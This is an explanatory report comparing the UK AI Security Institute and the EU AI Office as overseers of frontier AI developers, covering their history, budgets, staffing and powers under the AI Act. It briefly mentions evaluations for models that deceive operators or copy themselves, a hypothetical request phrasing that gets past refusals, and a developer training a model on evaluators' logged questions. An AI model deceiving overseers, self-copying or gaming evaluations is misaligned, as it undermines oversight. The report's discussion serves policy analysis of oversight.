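# The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office as overseers of frontier AI developers

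## The two bodies and what leverage means

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the European AI Office are public bodies that oversee the companies building the most capable AI models. AISI is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test new models, often before release, but it has no legal power over developers, who take part voluntarily. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It has fewer technical staff than AISI, but it supervises AI models under the EU AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the companies that supply them. It is hard to tell which body has done more to change what developers do, partly because developers often make changes for their own reasons.

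### AISI: from taskforce to Cabinet Office

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Rishi Sunak's government gave it an initial £100 million in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. (A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on huge amounts of data, that can do many different tasks.) Safety was only part of its job. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers also wanted "sovereign" national capability and wide adoption of the technology, and they planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services. They based the taskforce on the Covid vaccine taskforce, and it reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary.

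The emphasis shifted over the summer. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June and started hiring researchers. On 7 September ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. They explained in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems. Its advisory board included the machine-learning scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

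Britain then hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute that would test models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the safety research and testing went to the institute, while the work on public-sector uses and national capability stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

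The summit also gave the new institute its first basis for testing developers' models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in a session on testing: ten countries, the EU, and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models, and ministers told the UK Parliament that those attending had also committed to work with the institute on testing before deployment. No law required the companies to keep these promises, and the word "appropriate" gave them considerable discretion.

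*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the founding paper, states that the institute "is not a regulator". The institute would not certify any system as safe or bear any responsibility for decisions to release one. Its job was to find things out and pass them on, above all to governments. This was a more modest role than Sunak's government suggested when it talked at the time of making sure that developers did not mark their own homework.

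In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the year before, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, in a press release reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), and gave Parliament his reasons ten days later. In the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle argued that the institute worked on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on free speech or on what counts as bias. He also gave it a new criminal misuse team, to work jointly with the Home Office. Kyle presented this focus as what the institute had always done, but its remit had narrowed, at least on paper. In 2023 the government had promised work on bias and misinformation, and the founding paper had made societal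 impacts one of four testing priorities.

The latest move came in July 2026, when the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of Whitehall, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names Lord Vallance as its chair. The taskforce handles overall AI strategy and is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce, despite the shared name.

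AISI's website is not a reliable source for which part of government the institute belongs to. When De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) appeared there on 30 November, the footer still placed AISI in the abolished department. The government's current entry for the institute places it in the Cabinet Office.

AISI's leadership has also changed. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a startup founder and long-time government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director in August 2026. He replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to GCHQ. Nate Burnikell, head of safety in the original taskforce, became chief strategy officer. A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced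 that at the end of September Leung would give up her two full-time jobs as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

### The AI Office: one part of the Commission

The European Commission created the AI Office, which helps to enforce the AI Act, through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The decision came about a week before the EU's member states approved the Act (Munch, 2024, *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*) and about six months before the Act entered into force.

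The EU AI Office is part of the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the department for digital policy, rather than a separate agency, and works under that department's annual management plan, according to Hunton's *European Commission to Establish AI Office*. The powers to evaluate models, demand information and impose penalties therefore belong to the Commission, and the office's staff do the work that leads up to using them. The Commission, which also runs the EU's trade policy, would impose any fine on an American developer.

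In May 2026 the AI Office had six units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists the units as Excellence in AI and Robotics, Regulation and Compliance, AI Safety, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. Judging by their names, only Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety have much to do with supervision, while the other four promote AI or put it to use.

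The office's tasks are just as mixed. Staff write guidance on the AI Act, investigate possible breaches and help national authorities apply the law consistently across the member states. They also support the AI Board, on which those states sit, and run the AI Pact, a scheme for businesses that want to prepare for the Act early. Another programme, GenAI4EU, is meant to find uses for generative AI in 14 industrial sectors. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) also lists working with European standards bodies, coordinating the EU's network of "AI Factories", and speaking for the Commission at the G7, the G20 and the OECD itself. The office's total of more than 125 staff therefore includes people who do not oversee frontier developers.

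The British taskforce of 2023 was responsible for both AI promotion and safety. Ministers separated the two roles when they created the institute, whereas the Commission kept both in the AI Office.

### Which models, and what kind of test

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The term has no legal boundary, and the level of capability it refers to rises as models improve. This is not a problem for AISI, which needs no legal basis to take an interest in a model. But a body that enforces a law must be able to tell a company whether the law covers it, so the AI Act uses two narrower terms.

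A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. A large language model is an example, unlike a program that only analyzes X-rays. Systemic risk means large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause, for example to public health, public security or fundamental rights, and that could spread through all the products built on them. Developers of these most capable models have extra duties.

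To decide which models belong there, the Act starts from a number. It presumes that a model has the relevant level of capability if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and training consists of an enormous number of them. A common rule of thumb for the total is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

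where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to compute the model's prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. The total is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the line. With half the text it would come to 6 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would not apply.

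The figure is the total computation used in training, so a developer that uses twice as many chips for half as long arrives at the same number. Because it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do, a model below the threshold can outperform an older one above it if it has better data or methods. As training runs grow, the threshold also takes in models that are no longer anywhere near the frontier. It therefore serves as a presumption rather than a fixed rule. A developer can argue that its model lacks the capabilities in question, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

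Finding out what a model can actually do takes a model evaluation, which is a structured test of its abilities or tendencies. Testers pick an ability, write tasks that require it, run the model on them and score the results. The founding paper for AISI named four areas:

- abilities that would help someone do harm, for instance in hacking or in biology
- effects on society, such as manipulation and bias
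- the strength of the safeguards, which testers measure by attacking them
- signs that people could lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or to copy itself

Evaluations can show that a model has a capability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. If a model fails to write a working exploit, the testers may have prompted it badly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded in the same paper that evaluations may not find the limits of what a system can do.

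Pre-release testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer makes the model available to customers. Flaws are easiest to fix at that point. After release, people may already have exploited a flaw, and if the developer has published the model's weights (its parameters) for download, it can't recall the copies. Developers may also benefit from letting a government test their models, because some tests, such as those on weapons, require secret knowledge that only governments hold. A government tester can therefore tell a company things about its model that the company could not easily learn by itself.

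### When a developer's action counts as leverage

Leverage is the ability to make a developer disclose, test, change or delay something it would otherwise not have. An outsider can look for it in four effects:

1. The developer hands over information, such as test results or internal documents.
2. The developer gives access to a model.
3. The developer changes a safeguard or a policy.
4. The developer delays a release, or restricts it, for example to a small group of customers.

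Some of these demand more of a developer than others. Providing documents takes staff time and may reveal a secret, whereas delaying a release can lose the developer revenue and its lead over rivals. The first two are mostly means to the others, so a public body that receives every document and every model gains little beyond information if it never causes a safeguard to change.

Influence on a government is also distinct from leverage over developers. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing how uncertain this was. The next day Burnham read the passage to a committee of MPs and proposed four principles for AI, including independent checks on developers, perhaps by experts based inside the companies (transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate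 with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The Institute's influence here is real and may lead to something, but no developer has yet disclosed, changed or delayed anything merely because a prime minister stated a principle.

Even when one of the four effects does occur, there is a further test to pass: would the developer have done it anyway?

Suppose a hypothetical developer called Larch plans to release a model in six weeks and gives AISI early access. After ten days, the testers report a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals and produces working attack code. Larch repairs the safeguard and releases the model a week late. AISI may have had three of the four effects here, namely access, a changed safeguard and a delay. The repair and the delay count if nobody at Larch knew about the problem, but not if its engineers had already found it and set aside the same week to fix it, because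 AISI's report would then have made no difference.

The access is harder to judge. Larch may have wanted an outside test for its reputation, and might have hired a private firm if AISI had not existed. If so, AISI's contribution is limited to what its staff could find that the firm's could not.

The AI Act now requires Larch to send the Commission a safety framework, its written policy on which risks it measures and what it does about them. The framework Larch sends is 40 pages long, and 34 of those pages have been on its website for a year. If Larch would have kept those 34 pages up anyway, the law produced only the other six, but if Larch had been planning to take them down and kept them because of the law, the law is responsible for all 40, even though most of the text is unchanged.

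In practice, outsiders can see the order of events, what the developer admits, and how it treats models or markets that the public body doesn't reach. Nobody outside Larch sees the engineers' log or the abandoned plan. The evidence outsiders do have can mislead them. A developer may praise a government tester for the publicity, or play down a regulator's part to look voluntarily responsible. A legal power can also change companies' conduct before anyone uses it, if they expect a fine, and a count of formal demands and penalties would miss that effect.

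The test also fails when several bodies ask for the same thing. If AISI, its American counterpart and the Commission all want the same document from Larch, Larch would still write it if any one of them dropped the request. The test, applied to each body separately, would wrongly give none of them any credit. It makes more sense to ask first what the three achieved together, and then what each added, such as an earlier date or a chapter the other two had not asked for.

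## Budgets, staff and technical expertise

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more money and more technical staff than the EU AI Office, but the size of the gap depends heavily on who is counted. AISI publishes its annual budget on its website. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported AISI's funding from the 2025 Spending Review, which set British government budgets for several years. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, gave AISI's total headcount.

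The Commission publishes no single budget for the AI Office, and its staff numbers have come out piecemeal. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported figures from June 2026, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, answered a question from a member of the European Parliament. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave newer figures at the end of July.

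| Resource | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (before August 2026) | No single figure published |
| Multi-year allotment | £240 million (2025 Spending Review) | No single figure published |
| Money for outside experts | More than £15 million in research grants (before August 2026) | €9.08 million tender (2025) |
| All staff | About 250 (August 2025) | More than 140 (June 2026) |
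| Technical staff | More than 100 (before August 2026) | Most of the 40-plus people in the safety unit (June 2026) |
| Enforcement staff | None | 71 in two units (end of July 2026) |
| Planned growth | No figure | About 40 posts (2027) |
| Compute | Priority access to national programmes worth more than £1.5 billion (before August 2026) | No figure |

AISI's website still listed Adam Beaumont as interim director next to its figures, so they date from before August 2026.

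### Money

The £240 million and AISI's own figure of £66 million a year are probably the same money. Civil Service World does not say how many years the £240 million covers, but at £66 million a year it would last just over three and a half years.

A budget of £66 million for 250 people is £264,000 each, far more than civil servants usually earn. A good part of it must go on other things, such as computing, contractors and grants to outside researchers.

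The £1.5 billion for compute is the value of Britain's AI Research Resource and its programme for very large supercomputers, and is not part of AISI's budget. AISI shares these resources with other users but has priority access. The compute matters because a thorough evaluation may need thousands of runs. Testers also need their own machines if they want to retrain a downloadable model, for instance to see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

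The AI Office has depended from the start on money from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for areas such as supercomputing and cybersecurity. *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024) cites minutes of a meeting at which the Commission told national diplomats that the office would need about 100 people, 80 of them recruits and 20 transfers from elsewhere in the Commission. The Commission planned to fund the office by reallocating money within the programme, because it did not expect extra money from the EU's 2021–2027 budget. Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how it would redistribute the funds and wanted reassurance that the office would have enough staff.

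In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act that gives the AI Office extra duties. It planned to pay for most of the staff needed for those duties from the same fund, Digital Europe.

Transformer, citing the think tank Centre for Future Generations, put the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million and AISI's at £100 million. These figures are not very useful for comparing current spending, because the £100 million was the 2023 taskforce's initial grant, which was not only for safety work, and Transformer gives no period for the €46.5 million.

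A rough estimate is possible from the cost of staff. For the Digital Omnibus, the Commission expected 48 people on contract or on loan from national governments to cost about €4.9 million a year, or €101,000 each. Five permanent officials would cost €0.94 million, or €188,000 each. Applying these rates to the 71 people in the two enforcement units gives

71 × €101,000 ≈ €7.2 million, if none of them are permanent officials

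71 × €188,000 ≈ €13.3 million, if all of them are.

The AI Office also tendered for outside help with assessing models, in contracts worth €9,080,000 according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. If the contracts run for two to four years, they add between €2.3 million and €4.5 million a year, bringing the total for supervising AI developers to roughly €10 million to €18 million a year. At the exchange rates Transformer used, AISI's £66 million is about €75 million, or four to eight times as much. The true ratio is probably a little lower, because the estimate excludes the AI Office's spending on computing and on experts outside the tender.

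At the same rates, paying all 140 people in the AI Office would cost €14 million to €26 million. This makes the gap look smaller, but the sum includes units that promote AI in areas such as health care and robotics.

### Why the headcounts conflict

Press reports have variously put the EU's enforcement team at 36, 38, about 40, 53 and 71 people. Most of these figures are right, but they cover different groups of staff.

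The figure of 36 staff comes from Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), which counted only the evaluation unit. By September, a Czech article, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), was presenting the same 36 officials as the entire team enforcing the Act at European level. That leaves out the regulation and compliance unit, which does the legal work. The two units together had 71 people, according to Politis.

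In the June reply, Virkkunen put the safety unit at more than 40, but the figure in late July was 36. Some people may have left, or one figure may count all posts and the other only filled ones. The Commission has not explained the difference. In late September the New York Times still gave the figure as "about 40", according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A range of 36 to just over 40 is therefore reasonable.

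On 31 July, McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are most likely the 38 new posts that the Commission had requested for the omnibus duties, which Politis rounded to 40 and expected to become available during 2027. The Commission had originally planned for them to start around the middle of 2026. If these are the same posts, most of the team had still to be recruited two days before the fining powers began.

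The Commission estimated that the omnibus duties would take 53 people, 15 of whom would be existing staff moved from other tasks. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported all 53 as additional hires.

The Commission asked for the 38 posts because it thought its current staff could handle only their existing duties, and the new duties mostly concern products built on AI models. Unless managers assign some of the new staff to frontier models, the number of people supervising those models may hardly rise in 2027 despite the planned growth. It could fall, depending on where the 15 come from.

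The office has also been slow to reach its staffing targets. In May 2024 the Commission said that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A year later, Euronews (2025) put the number of posts at 100 and reported that the office planned to reach 140 by the end of 2025. By autumn it had more than 125 people and planned to recruit another 35 before the new year, for a total of at least 160. Virkkunen gave the figure of "more than 140" in June 2026, two years after the office was first due to reach it.

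### Comparing the people who assess models

In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, counted over 150 people at the British institute and about 30 at the AI Office (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). He concluded that a single country had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight, even though it had no law to implement.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the AI Office. Voss counted everyone at AISI, including policy and operations staff, but only those at the AI Office who worked specifically on the AI Act. Counting the whole office, about 85 people, gives a ratio of 1.8 to 1, but this overstates the AI Office's oversight staffing because many of those people had nothing to do with overseeing AI companies.

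The same problem comes up with today's figures:

| AISI staff counted | AI Office staff counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (250) | Everyone (140) | 1.8 to 1 |
| Technical staff (100) | Safety unit (40) | 2.5 to 1 |
| Technical staff (100) | Technical staff in the safety unit (21 to 40) | 2.5 to 4.8 to 1 |
| Everyone (250) | Both enforcement units (71) | 3.5 to 1 |
| Everyone (250) | Safety unit, on the lower count (36) | 6.9 to 1 |

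The closest like-for-like comparison is between technical staff. Virkkunen said only that a majority of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so the unit could have anywhere from 21 to nearly 40 technical staff. If it has 30, AISI has a little over three technical staff for each one in the unit.

Three to one is only a rough estimate of the ratio of people who assess models at the two bodies, because neither says how many people run tests. AISI's technical staff also research how to align and control AI systems and how society can adapt to them, and some may never test a new model. The AI Office's safety unit does compliance work as well as evaluations, and the other enforcement unit may also have some engineers.

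The staffing gap has narrowed since Voss wrote, at least by Voss's method, which compares all AISI staff with only the people who enforce the AI Act. That ratio was 5 to 1 in December 2024 and is now about 3.5 to 1. The ratio of all AISI staff to all AI Office staff has stayed at 1.8 to 1, because both bodies have grown by about two thirds.

### Why AISI hires more easily

Pay is part of the explanation. Transformer found AI Office job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Those salaries are good for most professions, but leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers more than a million dollars a year. AISI can't match those companies either, but it can pay more than the civil service normally does. The Commission has rigid pay scales and little room to improve an offer to a candidate it badly wants.

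The type of contract may matter too. Of the 53 people the Commission wanted for the omnibus duties, 43 were contract agents, whom it usually employs for a fixed term, five were national experts lent by member states' governments, and only five were permanent officials. Contract agents do not have to pass the open competition for permanent posts, so the Commission can hire them more easily. But a fixed term is a weak incentive to leave a company job and move to Brussels.

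Nationality further limits whom the AI Office can hire. According to Transformer, its staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. AISI advertises that it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and it is based in London, where many European AI researchers already live. Britons have not been EU citizens since Brexit, so the AI Office's rule excludes most of AISI's domestic hiring pool.

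Despite the citizenship rule, EU institutions may employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions, the Commission told Euronews. Political opposition can be a greater obstacle. Euronews cited Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist whom the Commission chose for a senior post with a say in penalties on big technology companies. She withdrew after a backlash joined by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. An American researcher applying to supervise American AI developers could face similar opposition.

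The Commission also takes several months to hire someone, and Transformer reported that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. By contrast, Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that the institute worked like a startup within government, and its founders deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

The AI Office has still hired good people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and the safety unit's early staff included Jan Brauner, an AI researcher from Oxford and RAND, as well as people from Google and AISI. The office's worst recruitment failures were in senior posts. In autumn 2025 the safety unit still had no permanent head, and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for that post had closed in December 2024.

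In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel warned that the adviser would strongly influence hiring, and that the office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified adviser. They urged the Commission to look beyond its own officials. It eventually did, announcing in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* at the end of July 2026 that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety, verification and control of AI systems.

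Abate looks like the kind of candidate Petropoulos and Reddel had in mind, but he arrived about 19 months after applications closed. By then the office had overseen the drafting of the code of practice, and the rules for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year. His job also covers innovation and AI adoption, so he won't spend all his time on testing.

### How many supervisors the AI Office needs

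The think tank Pour Demain compared the EU AI Office's projected staff and budget with the enforcement work it will face and judged both inadequate, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Christoph doesn't explain how Pour Demain derived its figure of 160 people from a workload. Pour Demain could have estimated the hours each task would take, or it could have made a comparison with other regulators. The task estimate would be much stronger evidence. Without knowing the method, the figure is better read as an informed judgement than as a measurement.

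In September 2026, AI Founders reported that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had signed an open letter asking the Commission for 160 people by 2030. The article compared this with the 36 officials in the evaluation unit, which makes the request look like more than a fourfold increase. The two enforcement units together have 71 people, and 160 is a little more than double that. If all of the roughly 40 posts expected in 2027 went to supervising models, the total would rise to about 111, still 49 short of the request.

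A figure of 160 is not high by the Commission's own standards. In the European Commission's *Answer for question E-001868/25* (2025), Virkkunen gave a target of 202 full-time posts by the end of 2025 for the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Voss had wanted more than 200 for the AI Office's two enforcement units by the same date.

### Buying in expertise

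The AI Office may not need as many staff of its own as AISI. AISI has to employ testers because testing is what it does, while the AI Office can require developers to hand over their own results, appoint independent experts to examine a model and hire contractors for specialised work. It still needs enough skilled staff to notice when developers' results are wrong, just as a tax authority needs enough good accountants to notice errors in companies' books.

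The Commission has already bought in some help. Its tender has six lots, five of which each cover one kind of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks

The EU AI Office wanted contractors to help it monitor compliance and assess the risks of general-purpose models, according to its official notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*. The work includes workshops on how each risk could play out. The Commission can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began, and on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

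This is useful, but €9.08 million across six lots averages only about €1.5 million each, and experts are scarce. Christoph thinks the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the AI Office's own staff. Some of these evaluators may depend on developers for contracts or early access to models, which would make it harder for them to judge those developers impartially.

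The AI Office also needs staff who can judge the quality of technical work. If a contractor reports that a model failed every hacking task, someone at the office has to know whether the contractor gave the model the right tools and enough attempts. That person also has to be able to see which tests are missing from a developer's own results. Outside experts can advise, but if nobody on staff can follow their reasoning, the office is in practice accepting whatever its contractors or the developers tell it. AISI also funds outside researchers, and has more than 100 technical staff to judge their work.

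Developers already pay for the tests they run themselves, and the Commission could also charge them for the tests it runs. It proposed similar fees in the Digital Omnibus for companies whose high-risk AI products need an outside assessment before they go on sale. But those fees were for assessing products, and the Commission did not plan to fund any of the 53 omnibus staff from fees.

A levy on frontier developers would help the Commission's budget more than its hiring. The Commission could afford more posts, but it would still have to fill them under its own pay scales and nationality rules. If it spent the money on contractors instead, it would be competing for the same few evaluators.

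## What the law lets each body demand

The AI Office can require developers to provide documents, give access to their models and take corrective measures. AISI has a larger technical staff but none of these powers. The EU powers are exclusive, so under Article 88 of the AI Act national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models but can't take over a case themselves.

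### What developers owe under the AI Act

The Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a model, which is normally the company that developed it. The European Commission publishes the current text article by article, with the amendments of July 2026 included. Under *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office on request
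- give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

A provider that releases its model under a free licence, with the weights and architecture public, is exempt from the first two requirements. This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer must still complete the paperwork for a frontier model released this way.

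Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using it. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. Signing the code of practice is one way to show compliance. A provider that doesn't sign must show that its own method of complying is adequate.

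All of this is self-assessment. Larch, the hypothetical developer from earlier, would choose the tests, run them and write up the results, and wouldn't need anyone's permission to release the model afterwards. The Commission's powers exist to check Larch's work.

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor notes that providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. This extension matters little at the frontier, where developers replace their best models several times a year.

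### From an information request to a recall

| Power | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs it to assess compliance, or the scientific panel gives good reasons for wanting it | Commission |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The documents are not enough to assess compliance, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board |
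| Order to comply (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Commission |
| Order to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern | Commission |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Commission |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | The developer offers them during a dialogue | Commission |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | Commission, with review by the EU's Court of Justice |

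Under Article 91, the Commission can request information from a developer without suspecting a breach. It can ask for the documentation that developers must already keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer can let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they write.

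Before making a formal request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the office has called less formal "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool and may turn to its formal powers if they don't settle its concerns.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate any general-purpose model if the developer's documents leave its compliance in doubt. For models with systemic risk, the office can also carry out an evaluation to investigate the risk itself, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, though an alert is not required. The office must consult the AI Board, but the Board cannot veto an evaluation.

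The Act mentions access through APIs, the interfaces by which outside software sends requests to a model, and access to source code. An evaluator would learn fairly little about a large language model from source code alone, because most of the model's behaviour depends on its weights. The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), address this by letting it ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while the model is running. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and for more if the evaluation requires it.

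The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off logging. If Larch hosts the model during an evaluation, its logs would show every question the evaluators asked. Larch could then train the model to do well on those questions, or at least learn what the Commission was worried about.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to look at their contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract counts against an expert's independence but doesn't automatically disqualify them, which is probably sensible when so few people can do the work. The developer can object to an expert in writing.

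Under Article 93, the Commission can request changes after an evaluation, or in some cases without one. Although these are called requests, ignoring one can lead to a fine. The most drastic are to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These measures would do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which makes developers based outside the EU appoint a representative inside it. Oddly, the list leaves out Article 55. Suppose Larch never ran the adversarial tests that Article 55 requires. Read literally, Article 93 doesn't let the Commission just tell Larch to run them. The Commission could evaluate the model and, if it found a serious concern, order Larch to reduce the risk. It could also restrict the model or fine Larch for the breach. All of these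 are slower or harsher than ordering the tests.

The July rules also gave the Commission the power to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market.

Interim measures are the closest thing in EU law to a power to stop a release, but their legal footing looks less secure than that of the other powers. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention them. The Commission introduced them in an implementing regulation, which is supposed to fill in the details of a law that Parliament and the member states have already passed. A developer whose release the Commission had blocked could argue in court that such a power is more than a detail.

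If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a risk, the Commission can also make the offer binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law. The Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks its promise, the measures don't work, the provider supplied misleading information or the model's risks change significantly.

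Commitments may have more effect than the Commission's other powers, because both sides have reasons to use them. The developer avoids a fine and the publicity of a long case. The Commission, which has a small enforcement staff, gets a safeguard without years of litigation. But it might accept a vague commitment just to close the case.

### How large a fine can be

*Article 101* has a single ceiling:

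maximum fine = the larger of 3% × T and €15 million

where T is the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. The two amounts are equal when T = €15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million. Below that turnover the €15 million figure sets the ceiling, and above it the 3% does.

If Larch had a turnover of €4 billion, its maximum fine would be 3% of that, or €120 million, which is eight times the €15 million figure. For a smaller developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. For a research company with hardly any sales, €15 million could be more than it earns in a year.

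The Commission wouldn't normally impose the maximum fine. It must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer has made, including those in a code of practice.

The same ceiling applies to four kinds of conduct: breaking the Act's rules on models, failing to answer a request for information properly, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a request under Article 93. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for withholding information and refusing access. That tier is not in Article 101. It probably comes from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products (see the table of penalties in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*).

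For Larch, the mistake would put the maximum fine at €40 million instead of €120 million. It would also change Larch's incentives. A developer that knew an evaluation would expose a serious breach might do better to refuse access if the maximum fine for refusing were only a third of the maximum for the breach. It gains much less by refusing when the same maximum applies to both.

Even so, 3% of turnover is only about 11 days of revenue. Losing the EU market could cost a large developer more. If Larch made a fifth of its sales in the EU, or €800 million a year, the sales lost to a withdrawal would exceed the maximum fine after about eight weeks.

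But if a developer refuses to withdraw its model, the Commission's sanction is that same fine. Article 101 refers in passing to "periodic penalty payments", which would grow for as long as the developer refused, but it doesn't expressly give the Commission the power to impose them. Larch could in theory pay €120 million and keep selling. The Commission would presumably open a new case and fine it again, and Larch's business customers might leave in the meantime. A large developer with most of its profits at stake in Europe might still consider paying the fine and continuing to sell.

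### What a developer can contest

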